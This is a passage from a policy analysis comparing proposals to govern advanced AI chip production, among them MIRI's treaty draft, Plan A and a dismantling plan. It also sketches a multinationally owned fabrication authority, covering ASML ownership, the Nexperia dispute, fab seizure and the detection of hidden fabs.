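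Both proposals start with the United States and its allies, and neither settles what to do about China. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely form without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the export controls and Western fear of espionage. He points out that his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to the chips those controls deny it. O'Keefe leaves membership open, but says the scheme would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a sympathetic review from Harvard's journal of law and technology, recommends inviting countries that could become technologically independent even if they are not like-minded, since those left out might form a rival bloc. This is sound advice for any supplier club, but following it would mean admitting China, the main target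 of current export controls.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and two co-authors, relies on export controls without a formal club. It proposes treating AI chips as states now treat enriched uranium, with national ownership, export licences and records of where the material is. It does not revive the 1946 proposal for international ownership. The controls are mainly a defence against terrorists and rogue states, and the paper also urges the United States to make more chips at home. Against a rival great power, it relies on deterrence. A state that tries to dominate through AI should expect others to sabotage its projects, first with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, with strikes on data centres.

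### Production under international inspection

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers AI much smarter than humans a threat to human survival, published a more demanding plan in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would create a coalition open to all states and led by the United States and China, the first members of its executive council. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover models of a kind several companies have already trained.

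The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory and monitor how their owners use them. It would restrict exports of chips and the inputs for making them. It could impose sanctions and visa bans on states that refused to cooperate, and it would disrupt a forbidden project if it had to. MIRI accepts that the plan would give up the American lead in AI and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

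Fab inspectors could do much less on their own to enforce a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP. On the assumptions used earlier for a 10^26 run, a developer could complete a 10^24 run in 100 days with about 290 accelerators, which a fab could make from seven wafers. A large fab probably scraps more wafers than that in an ordinary month. Fab inspectors could still list the chips that other inspectors would have to find, but enforcing the ban would depend on what those other inspectors saw in data centres.

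MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, put a related draft treaty on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with more detail about the factories. The accompanying commentary suggests that monitoring start at the plants that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, then follow the chips through packaging, testing and server assembly. Inspectors could identify AI chips by their large memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI. The same plants could still sell ordinary phone chips.

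The draft treaty would control chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. Sales of AI chips to member states would normally be approved, but sales of equipment would carry no such presumption. An AI chip is useful for a few years, whereas a fab can produce chips for many. The commentary's particular concern is that a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. States outside the treaty could not buy chips or equipment, but they could rent computing power in member states, where the treaty's agency would monitor its use. If inspectors could not monitor chip production and prevent smuggling, the fallback would be a ban on making any new AI chips.

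The draft would also slow progress in chip technology. *Article VIII* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty restricts research that advances the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. The treaty's agency would classify this research as either controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring, but member states would have to stop banned work and could not help anyone else do it, whether by funding, teaching or publishing.

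If such a rule stopped chips from improving, a treaty's fixed definition of the leading edge would stay meaningful for longer. But the same improvements in fabrication serve both phones and accelerators. If the agency banned them, it would in effect freeze the whole leading-edge industry, including the High-NA machines that Intel and Samsung plan to use in production. The ban on publishing could also face constitutional problems in the United States. The article's notes mention the American doctrine that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an account of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the doctrine violated free speech.

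### Plan A and its two inspectors

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. It describes what the group thinks governments should do, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains the chip rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The US and Chinese governments would tell the companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors to check. All chips, including the 98.5 percent of existing ones that the project expects the governments to find, would go to data centres that both sides could inspect. His later article on the blog, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance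 State*, lists the rules. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Eventually the chips would carry cryptographic software that let either government halt them at any time.

Alexander thinks controlling new chips would be easy, because every important designer and factory is in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". This underrates the smaller suppliers. The Dutch parliament was willing to hold up Urenco's deliveries to Brazil, and the Netherlands now has ASML. Under Plan A, countries other than the two powers would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to AI systems and a share of future wealth, but would have little or no vote. Much like the smaller shareholders in Eurodif, they would have a claim on the output but no control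 over supply.

The plan also doesn't settle how the United States and China would resolve disputes. In one episode of the scenario, their presidents disagree over whether to ban a new training method and argue until one gives way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that governments would be reluctant to give a rival the power to cripple their economy without first having a procedure for handling disagreements. One of the scenario's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, and that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present. Urenco's formal rule for such cases was unanimity, but its members were allies.

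Plan A's supporters describe the deal as trustless, meaning that it would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each government would still have to trust the initial declarations of how many chips exist, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors, and believe that the other side was not using inspections to spy. Spying is a particular concern at a fab, because the manufacturing process is the secret that rivals most want.

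### Dismantling the supply chain

On 2 April 2026, in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, the AI researcher David Krueger called for getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them (Krueger, 2026). He argues that an international commitment, with ways for countries to check on one another, would make this last. He thinks an agreement between the United States and China might bring in other countries. Governments could buy out the companies and pay people well to hand in chips missing from official records. Further programmes would stop anyone from rebuilding the industry.

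Krueger writes that no single employee at TSMC knows how to make an advanced chip, because the expertise belongs to the company as a team. He says this is why Chinese industrial espionage has failed there. If he is right, breaking up the team would probably make the knowledge hard to recover, so a shutdown would be difficult to reverse if governments later decided they had been too cautious.

He estimates that consumers would lose little, since phones and laptops have not improved much recently and going back a decade in hardware would mainly mean giving up AI. TSMC's accounts suggest a much larger loss. More than three-quarters of its wafer revenue comes from processes of 7 nanometres or finer, all of which it introduced within the past ten years. Those lines also supply chips for phones, computers and servers. TSMC's customers would have to redesign these products for older fabs, which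 are unlikely to have enough spare capacity.

A shutdown would meet one of the 1946 consultants' conditions better than any scheme that keeps the fabs open. If nobody may lawfully run a leading-edge fab, operating one is itself a violation, so inspectors need not find out what it is making. But the consultants' authority would also have supplied fuel for national reactors. Krueger's plan has no such supplier, so states would give up the chips and get only safety in return. They would also have to agree soon, because dismantling, he argues, becomes less effective as chipmaking spreads and more chips accumulate.

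### Whether chip controls need a surveillance state

Critics of Plan A called its chip rules a step towards a global surveillance state. *Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this case most carefully, focusing on data centres. On its interpretation, the plan would give governments physical access to nearly all use of AI, in readable form, through taps on data centres' optical cables. If most business and politics came to be conducted through AI, governments would have access to almost everything.

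The plan would protect some consumers by having companies keep no record of what they ask. According to the critique, this guarantee would cover computing power equal to at most 100,000 H100s worldwide. A weaker guarantee would cover up to 100 million, and up to 100 billion, a million times the fully protected amount, would have none. A government could also drop the protection and keep the rest of the plan. The scenario's writer replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that the main alternatives would lead to worse surveillance.

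Alexander responds to the broader charge that regulating chips at all is dystopian. He compares the rules with American controls on medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and pharmacies also have to register and accept inspections. Those controls annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, he writes, but have not created a police state. He expects Plan A to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent and to move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of regulatory burden. These are guesses, and he first estimated that the burden would rise from the 40th to the 75th percentile.

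He also argues that phones and laptops could stay outside the system, because 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world would have to work together to train one leading model. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, governments might have to cap it or require the devices to use chips that could not train AI. He concedes that Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be a real loss of freedom.

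The comparison with medicines is persuasive for factories. Leading-edge chips come from about ten sites owned by three companies, and inspectors can count wafers there without learning what anyone asks a chatbot. But the comparison does not answer the complaint about data centres, where inspectors would be checking how people use the chips. This favours controlling fabrication, though the advantage shrinks as the limit on training falls. If a developer can break the limit with seven wafers' worth of chips, inspectors have to check data centres anyway.

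Krueger presents dismantling as a way to avoid mass surveillance. He fears that if dangerous AI slowly becomes cheaper to build, governments will watch more and more of what people do, whereas they would have less to watch in a world with few advanced chips. He accepts, though, that governments might have to monitor people who once worked in the industry, in case they restart production in secret.

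### Why these proposals stop short of joint ownership

None of these plans would make an international body the owner of a fab or of ASML.

| Proposal | Owner of the fabs | Inspectors | Who receives chips | Response to violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Existing companies | The club's experts and other members, checking national AI rules | Members | Expulsion and loss of access to chips |
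| Secure Chips Agreement | Existing companies | An International AI Agency for national rules; auditors for the chip registry | Countries the agency certifies | No new advanced chips until they comply |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Companies, with more fabs in the United States | Exporting governments | Licensed buyers | Loss of supply; sabotage of a rival's most threatening AI projects |
| MIRI's drafts | Existing companies | A treaty agency, with checks by the United States and China | Treaty members | Sanctions, visa bans and disruption of forbidden projects |
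| Plan A | Existing companies | American and Chinese auditors | Licensed customers with inspected data centres | Either power can halt the other's chips |
| Dismantling | None, after government buyouts | Governments, checking one another | Nobody | Not specified |

The clearest political reason comes from O'Keefe, who thinks that nobody yet knows how to design an international regulator that states would trust to govern their AI industries directly, and that governments will guard their sovereignty. He was writing about regulation, but a body that owned the factories would need even more trust. Belfield favours export conditions because the controls already exist and governments can extend them in small steps. He does support shared ownership at another stage, through a public-private project in which the United States and its allies would jointly train the most advanced models.

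The commentary on MIRI's treaty draft argues for inspection on the grounds that inspectors could monitor the few plants that make AI chips, and that continued production would preserve the benefits of permitted AI. Plan A assumes that the two strongest governments can already command the factories, so they would gain little from owning them.

These are good reasons to begin with inspection, but inspection leaves the governments that host fabs in a strong position. A host could stop exports, or leave the agreement and keep its factories. To guard against withdrawal, the MIRI commentary proposes tight limits on equipment sales, which would restrain a country new to chipmaking but not Taiwan, South Korea or the United States, which already have fabs. Joint ownership would not remove the danger either, since a government can seize a plant on its soil whoever owns it. But joint ownership could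 give states without fabs a contractual share of the output and a vote on where new plants go, which inspection cannot.

The difference matters more if the aim is to limit the number of chips. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one participant proposed heavily restricting the supply of computing power while letting research on algorithms continue, and guessed that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. Someone would then have to decide how many accelerators the world makes each year and who gets them. Inspectors can check whether factories keep to a quota, but the factories' owners would lose money by complying, and their governments would have reason to argue for a larger quota.

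## How a multinationally owned fabrication authority would work

No published proposal contains a charter for a body that would own advanced chipmaking on behalf of many states, so this section builds its own design from the nearest precedents. These are the 1946 plan, Urenco, and several deals in which governments or customers bought stakes in chip companies.

### What the authority would own

The authority could buy the leading-edge fabs, buy ASML, or buy only enough voting shares in ASML to control its decisions. ASML now sells its EUV machines outright, but an authority that controlled the company could lease them instead, as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed in 1946 for reactor fuel. The authority would keep title to each machine, and the lease would give its inspectors the right to enter every fab that had one.

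| What the authority takes | Rough cost | What it could control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leading-edge fabs | Well over $1 trillion | Every design and every wafer | It would have to run the phone and computer industries' factories |
| All of ASML | More than $400 billion | New EUV machines, spare parts and service | It would not see what the fabs make |
| A majority of ASML's votes only | Compensation for the loss in share value | The same as full ownership of ASML | It depends on Dutch company law |
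| EUV machines already in fabs, added to either ASML option | At most about €76 billion | Entry to every fab that uses EUV | It misses fabs that use only DUV machines |

The last cost is the number of machines in use (314) multiplied by the 2025 average price (€242 million), which is too high for older models. The figure of 314 comes from an ASML document that Jacobs describes in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*.

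Control without full ownership is common in Dutch companies. ASML has a foundation that can defend against a hostile takeover by exercising an option on preference shares with up to half the votes. A treaty could create a similar foundation and let member states appoint its directors, while private investors kept their shares and dividends. Combined with leases, this is the cheapest arrangement that covers both the machines and the fabs that use them, and it would leave TSMC, Samsung and Intel in charge of their own factories.

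### Paying the present shareholders

Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought part of ASML in 2012 without diluting its other owners. Under the programme that ASML (2012) announced in July, Intel agreed to buy up to 15 percent at €39.91 a share. TSMC then bought 5 percent and Samsung 3 percent. ASML (2012) published the final terms in August, with a total price of €3.85 billion for the 23 percent.

ASML paid all of that money to its other shareholders and, as ASML (2012) confirmed in November, merged every 100 of their shares into 77. A shareholder with 100 shares ended up with 77 shares and about €918 in cash, the price of the other 23. The customers separately promised €1.38 billion for research over five years.

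An authority could buy 51 percent of ASML in the same way, leaving an investor who had 100 shares with 49. At a market value of $400 billion, the stake would cost about $204 billion, roughly the annual budget of the European Union. The real price would probably be higher, because buyers usually pay a premium for control and the shares would rise once investors heard of the plan.

Intel announced in August 2025 that the American government would get 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, at $20.47 each. The government covered the $8.9 billion price with grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents from a shareholder's lawsuit over the deal. According to Intel's notes, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's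 lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

The Los Angeles Times column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) objects to the deal on the grounds that a government stake in one company puts more promising competitors at a disadvantage and invites corruption. An authority's members would also be regulators and large customers of the companies it bought, so they could be accused of forcing the price down. An independent valuation, with a right of appeal to arbitrators, would be a sensible precaution against that charge.

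### Votes and membership

A shareholding can be a poor guide to the holder's influence. In 2012 a Dutch foundation held TSMC's new shares in ASML and gave TSMC receipts with limited voting rights (ASML 2012). Intel and Samsung had the same arrangement, which protected ASML's independence from three customers that compete with one another. For six years, none of them could hold more than 19.9 percent of ASML's shares.

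The American stake in Intel is also formally passive. The government has no board seat and no right to inside information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. Yet Intel's chief executive contacted the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, before the company sold $20 billion of new shares in August 2026, and Lutnick approved the sale, according to a Semafor report cited in Asianet Newsable's *US Government Reportedly Won't Participate In INTC's First Stock Sale Since 1971*. A government that hands out subsidies and export licences can influence a company without votes. The largest states would have such influence over an authority whatever its charter's terms, which is a reason to give smaller members more votes than their share of the funding would give them.

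The following table is one illustration of how a council might divide 100 votes.

| Member | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 15 |
| China | 15 |
| Taiwan | 15 |
| Japan | 10 |
| Netherlands | 10 |
| South Korea | 10 |
| Germany | 5 |
| All other members together | 20 |

If decisions need 67 votes, any group with 34 can block them. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together have 35, and China and the smaller members combined also have 35. The six members that dominate the supply chain today have 65, so they would need the support of China or a few importing states to decide anything.

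Urenco's governments decide unanimously on transfers of technology, and the states that supply EUV technology would probably insist on the same rule. Baruch's rule against vetoes would suit violations better. A member accused of seizing a plant or diverting chips should not be able to vote on its own case or veto the decision.

Taiwan's seat would be hard to arrange. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and China objects to treaties that treat it as a state. The World Trade Organization admitted it in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and IAEA inspectors work at its nuclear plants although it does not belong to the agency. A chip authority could use a similar formula, but China might still refuse to give Taiwan an equal number of votes.

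The founders would also decide who could join later. The American government set strict terms for EUV LLC, the research partnership that Intel led from 1997. Intel agreed to cover all the national laboratories' EUV costs, but a "net U.S. benefit" clause required participants to use the results to support American manufacturing. VerWey records that ASML promised an American factory comparable in scale to its Dutch one and agreed to buy 55 percent of its machines' components from American suppliers. The German chipmaker Infineon offered $10 million for admission. The partnership's former head later wrote that excluding Japanese suppliers had prevented robust competition in EUV. An authority would be more open if its treaty set conditions for membership and required it to admit any state that met them.

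### Management and process knowledge

TSMC's joint ventures abroad offer a model for separating ownership from operation. TSMC holds 86.5 percent of its joint venture at Kumamoto in Japan, and Sony, Denso and Toyota hold the rest. It also holds 70 percent of a plant under construction at Dresden in Germany, where Bosch, Infineon and NXP hold 10 percent each. The minority owners are customers who want chips made nearby, while TSMC provides the manufacturing process and runs the factories. The Japanese and German governments pay large subsidies but own no shares.

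These ventures are a limited test, because the first Kumamoto plant and the Dresden plant are for chips of 12 to 28 nanometres, well short of the leading edge. A customer with a 10 percent stake also has little reason to quarrel with the company that knows how to run the plant. Still, the industry is familiar with the arrangement, and an authority could likewise set the rules for a fab and contract daily operation to TSMC, Samsung or Intel. ASML's managers would answer to a board appointed by the council, and the treaty would forbid them to take instructions from any single government.

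Making advanced chips takes several kinds of knowledge, and the authority does not need all of them. ASML and its suppliers know how to build the machines, each foundry has its own recipes for using them, and firms such as Nvidia own the chip designs. If the authority collected the foundries' recipes in one place, it would repeat Urenco's mistake of giving a thief more to steal. A safer rule would be to leave each recipe with the company that developed it and let inspectors see the quantities and types of chips, but not the process settings.

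The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report on atomic energy warned that an authority that did not do its own research would not recognise new dangers. The chip authority would need engineers who could tell whether a fab was evading the rules, and most people with that skill work for the companies they would inspect. It could hire them for long terms and bar them from returning to a competitor for some years afterwards, but it would have to pay them higher salaries.

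The American Department of Energy kept a royalty-free right to use the EUV LLC partnership's technology for defence. Every member of a fabrication authority might ask for the same right, and an authority meant to reassure rivals could hardly grant it to one member and refuse another.

### Allocation and price

ASML's investors got no exclusive rights in 2012, and ASML said that the technologies would benefit the entire industry and were not restricted to its partners. However, Intel committed to early orders, and customers commonly pay in advance to get a place in the queue. The German plant must accept outside customers and, in a shortage, give priority to orders that European authorities consider critical.

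An authority could write similar duties into its leases. For example, a lease might require a fab to sell 70 percent of its capacity on the open market, set aside 20 percent for member states in proportion to their shares, and keep 10 percent for emergencies. Members could use their entitlement or sell it to a licensed buyer.

Even a small entitlement could supply many accelerators. On the earlier assumption of 100,000 leading-edge wafers a month, the members' portion is 20,000 wafers, and a state with 5 percent of that gets 1,000. If it ordered only accelerators, at 40 working processors per wafer, it would receive 40,000 processors a month, more than the roughly 29,000 needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The authority would therefore have to guarantee members chips for phones, cars and computers but license accelerators separately, which would weaken the guarantee for the product members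 are most likely to want.

The authority's pricing would also determine who profits from scarce chips. At $20,000 a wafer, roughly the price reported in the press for recent processes, the 720 wafers for that run would cost $14.4 million. At $30,000 each, the finished accelerators would sell for about $870 million. Memory, packaging and design account for part of the difference, but much of it is profit from scarcity. If an authority limited the supply further and sold wafers at cost, designers and resellers would collect the extra profit. It could instead auction accelerator licences and divide the income among its members, including those without a chip industry. But members would then earn more when chips were scarce, and might vote to keep supply low.

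### Nexperia and the limits of legal ownership

A dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, has tested how much control ownership gives when two governments disagree. Nexperia is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Its headquarters are in Nijmegen, but much of its production is in China.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act over "serious governance shortcomings" at Nexperia, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that no minister had used the 1952 law before. The order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and personnel for a year. DutchNews.nl's *Minister to brief parliament on "historic" takeover at Nexperia* (2025) reports that an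 Amsterdam court found "well founded reasons to doubt" how the company was being run. The court suspended the chief executive and put Wingtech's voting rights under independent management.

China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which disrupted European and Japanese carmakers. On 19 November, after talks with Beijing, the Dutch government suspended its order, which had been in force for 50 days. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls the suspension "a constructive step". Wingtech did not recover its votes, and Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen lost control of the Chinese plants. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) reports that the plants stopped following headquarters' instructions in October and have since been approving Chinese wafer suppliers to replace European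 ones. Wingtech says the plants also built new information systems after headquarters blocked staff accounts, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*.

The courts have not settled the dispute. In August 2026 a Chinese court froze Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029 (The Standard, *Chinese court freezes 2.14 bln yuan of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case*, 2026). In November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*). Court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake in the company (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

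Wingtech lost control of Nexperia's headquarters despite owning the company, and Nexperia lost control of the Chinese plants it owned. In both cases, the host state's courts and local managers mattered more than who owned the shares. An authority formed as an ordinary Dutch company would be subject to the same Dutch law, and a future minister could freeze ASML's assets in an emergency. A treaty could give the authority immunity from national courts, as international organisations usually have, and name an arbitrator whose rulings every host accepts in advance. That would remove the legal route to a seizure, but a host could still use force.

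### What a seized fab could produce

Governments worry most about a seizure through a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could disable TSMC's EUV machines remotely. The Bangkok Post's version, *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, adds that ASML can force a shut-off as part of its regular servicing and updates, and that the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make TSMC's factories inoperable.

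ASML has been more open about monitoring. In 2026 American officials told the company they suspected that an EUV machine had reached China, though they published no evidence. ASML replied that it knew the location of all 340 it had made, including 26 out of service, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*. According to the document Jacobs describes, ASML can detect any "loss of connectivity" and customers cannot move a machine without its help.

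It is not publicly known whether a shut-off would work after an occupier cut the connection. A disconnected machine can't receive a shut-off command, but it would stop by itself if it needed a fresh authorisation every few days. ASML has not said that its machines work this way. An authority could require this design, and could treat deliberate disconnection as a violation in itself. Chipmakers would object that a fault in the authorisation system, or a cyberattack on it, could stop fabs around the world at once.

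An occupier would also run short of other things. TSMC and ASML publish no figures for this, so the times in the table are rough judgements.

| What the fab depends on | Time until output falls | What the occupier could try |
|---|---|---|
| Process engineers | Days, if they leave or destroy the recipes | Force or pay them to stay |
| Electricity | Days to weeks, if Taiwan's fuel imports stop | Give fabs priority over other users |
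| Chemicals and gases, many of them from Japan | Weeks to a few months | Use substitutes and accept a lower yield |
| EUV spare parts | Weeks for the first machines, months for most | Strip some machines to repair others |

Some customers' engineers already do routine maintenance under joint service contracts with ASML. This saves time in normal operation, but an occupier who captured TSMC's staff would have people who knew part of the job. The fab's older DUV machines would probably last longer than its EUV machines. VerWey cites an ASML estimate that a 7-nanometre chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV alone, so the plant could keep making useful chips, but at a much lower rate.

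Even a short period of production after a seizure could matter. A fab that normally finishes 30,000 wafers a month, and takes three months to process each one, holds about 90,000 unfinished wafers at any time. If the occupier ran such a fab for two more weeks, it would finish about 15,000 wafers. If a tenth of those carried accelerators, they would yield 60,000 processors, enough for two 10^26 runs at once. Three months at half speed would yield 180,000. The occupier could not quickly raise the proportion of accelerators, because a wafer's design is fixed once the fab has printed its first layers. The occupier would also need high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea.

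Seizing a fab would therefore give a state a stock of chips, but probably not a lasting industry. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar judgement about the lithography machines. Physical access could help a state copy parts faster and reveal some design choices, but it would not supply ASML's experience of making the whole system work, its relations with suppliers or its ability to maintain the machines.

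### Spreading the plants

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed spreading plants among countries to preserve a balance if one country seized the plants on its territory. That balance depends on the host's share of world capacity. If a host with share *s* seizes its plants and keeps them running, it has s / (1 − s) times as much capacity as all other countries combined. The ratio is nine to one for a host with 90 percent, about Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips in 2024, and one to three for a host with 25 percent.

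If the seized fabs soon failed, the main result would be a loss of supply for everyone who relied on them. The rest of the world would have a tenth of its former capacity for the three to five years it takes to build new fabs. China, which makes accelerators in its own DUV fabs, would lose less than its rivals. The consultants feared that a seizure would arm the state that carried it out, but with chip fabs, a state could gain an advantage just by putting them out of action.

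If Taiwan makes 90,000 of the assumed 100,000 leading-edge wafers a month, reducing its share to 25 percent without closing fabs would require raising world output to 360,000. The additional 260,000 would require about nine new sites outside Taiwan, each making 30,000. An authority created to limit the supply of AI chips would then have more than tripled the capacity to make them. It could close fabs in Taiwan instead, but Taiwan would have little reason to agree.

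New sites would also spread the knowledge of how to run them. Each would need several thousand trained people, some of whom would later work elsewhere. Gilli and colleagues argue that having a machine is not enough, because the hardest knowledge comes from long trial and error. People who operate a fab for years gain that experience, though they learn to use EUV machines, not to build them. The authority could limit the spread of knowledge by having visiting teams do the most sensitive work, or by keeping ASML's service staff separate from the host's engineers. Both measures would slow repairs and lower output.

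The safest hosts are countries that already know how to make advanced chips, such as the United States and its allies South Korea and Japan. Plants there would protect customers against the loss of Taiwan, but they would not give China the balance that the 1946 plan offered the Soviet Union. A leading-edge plant in China would provide that balance, but it would also teach the technology to Chinese engineers, whom the other members least want to train.

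### The argument that Taiwan's fabs deter attack

Many people in Taiwan see TSMC as a "silicon shield", a phrase that the journalist Craig Addison popularised around 2000. They believe that China would hesitate to attack Taiwan, and that the United States would defend it, because both countries need Taiwanese chips. If they are right, an authority that moved production elsewhere would make Taiwan less safe.

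The Nexperia case provides some evidence that dependence on chips can restrain a government, since a shortage of cheap components helped persuade the Dutch government to suspend its order over the company within two months. But the Dutch only had to give up control over a company, whereas Beijing would have to refrain from seizing what it regards as its own territory. American export controls have also weakened the deterrent effect of Taiwan's fabs on China, which can no longer buy the best chips that TSMC makes and so has less to lose if the fabs stop.

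In 2021 the scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan strengthen deterrence by threatening to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded. Disabling the fabs remotely would have a similar effect with less damage. But either threat works only if China's leaders want the fabs, and they may want the island whether or not the fabs survive.

Joint ownership could partly replace the protection Taiwan gets from other countries' dependence on its chips. An attack on Taiwan would then also be an attack on the property of dozens of states, and perhaps on their staff. Those states would probably impose sanctions, but few would send troops. Taiwan could reasonably demand that the authority keep a minimum level of production on the island, even though this would slow the spread of plants to other countries.

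### What each state would gain and give up

| State | Main gains | Main losses |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | A recognised seat and more governments with an interest in its safety | Freedom to decide how TSMC expands, and part of the shield if plants move |
| Netherlands | Shared responsibility for decisions that now expose it to pressure from both sides | National control over its most valuable company |
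| United States | Inspection of Chinese fabs and a limit on Chinese output | The power to cut China off on its own decision |
| China | Lawful access to leading-edge chips and a vote on the rules | An independent leading-edge industry, and secrecy about its fabs |
| Chip-importing states | A contractual supply and a share of the income | The freedom to build leading-edge fabs of their own |

Deciding alone on ASML's exports has recently exposed the Netherlands to pressure from both America and China. According to The Economist, the MATCH Act, a bill in the American Congress, would stop ASML from servicing many of the DUV machines already in China and give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar rules or face American penalties. China has given itself the power to punish foreign companies that obey American controls, and DUV exports to China brought in about a third of ASML's revenue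 in 2025. An authority could take some of this pressure off the Dutch government. But the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, objected to the bill on the ground that each country is the best judge of what its own companies should develop, which is also an argument against handing ASML to an authority.

Levine and Rosenberg's *A Long-Term Competitiveness Strategy for US Domestic Semiconductor Technology* says a country controls a critical technology if it has guaranteed access, can deny access to an adversary, can increase supply in a crisis, and leads in developing and selling the next generation. A multinational authority could promise the United States access and some emergency supply, but the United States could no longer deny access unilaterally and would have to share its lead. Losing unilateral denial may matter less than official policy suggests, because Washington has already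 allowed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which fabs make with EUV machines.

China would have to stop or open up its own lithography programme in return for access that other members could vote to withdraw. It would probably accept only if the treaty protected its supply in any dispute short of a proven violation. American negotiators would find that hard to grant, because they would most want to stop deliveries during a dispute over Taiwan.

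Importing states have the strongest objection on principle. Reserving a stage of chipmaking for the authority would give today's leading chipmakers legal protection for a lead that would otherwise be temporary. Taiwan and South Korea entered the industry late, with government help, and a similar rule fifty years ago might have kept them out. Shares in the authority's income would compensate latecomers for lost profits, but not for lost skills or independence.

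The authority could set aside some new plants for countries that have none, but that would spread the know-how its members want to contain. Alternatively, the authority's exclusive right to advanced fabrication could lapse after a fixed period, say fifteen years, unless two-thirds of the votes renewed it. Latecomers would then have a date to prepare for, and the leading companies would have to keep persuading the others that the danger still justified the rule.

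## Detecting hidden fabs and diverted chips

An authority with the sole right to make advanced chips would need to find any undeclared fabs and confirm that declared fabs made only what they reported. Nuclear inspectors have done much better with declared plants than with hidden ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that the IAEA's original system concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, and governments then gave the inspectors wider powers. Baker knows of no major failure under the strengthened system, although an undiscovered plant would not appear in the record.

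### Signs of an undeclared fab

A leading-edge fab takes years to build, and satellites can observe the construction. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists chip factories among the sites that remote sensing could identify by their appearance and heat. A commercial fab is a very large building with its own plants for purified water and industrial gases, usually next to a substation and rows of cooling equipment. Images of these features can suggest that a site makes chips, but they don't show which kind. A fab for the 28-nanometre chips used in cars looks much the same from above as one for 3-nanometre processors. China has lawfully built many fabs for older types of chip, so analysts would have many sites there to rule out.

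Electricity and water use help to show a site's size. A large leading-edge fab typically draws more than 100 megawatts, day and night, and takes in tens of thousands of tonnes of water a day. But a secret plant could be much smaller. To make the 720 wafers for one 10^26 FLOP training run in a year, it would have to finish only 60 a month. It would still need at least one of almost every machine in a full-size fab, and a single EUV machine uses about a megawatt. In total, it would probably draw several megawatts, as many ordinary factories do.

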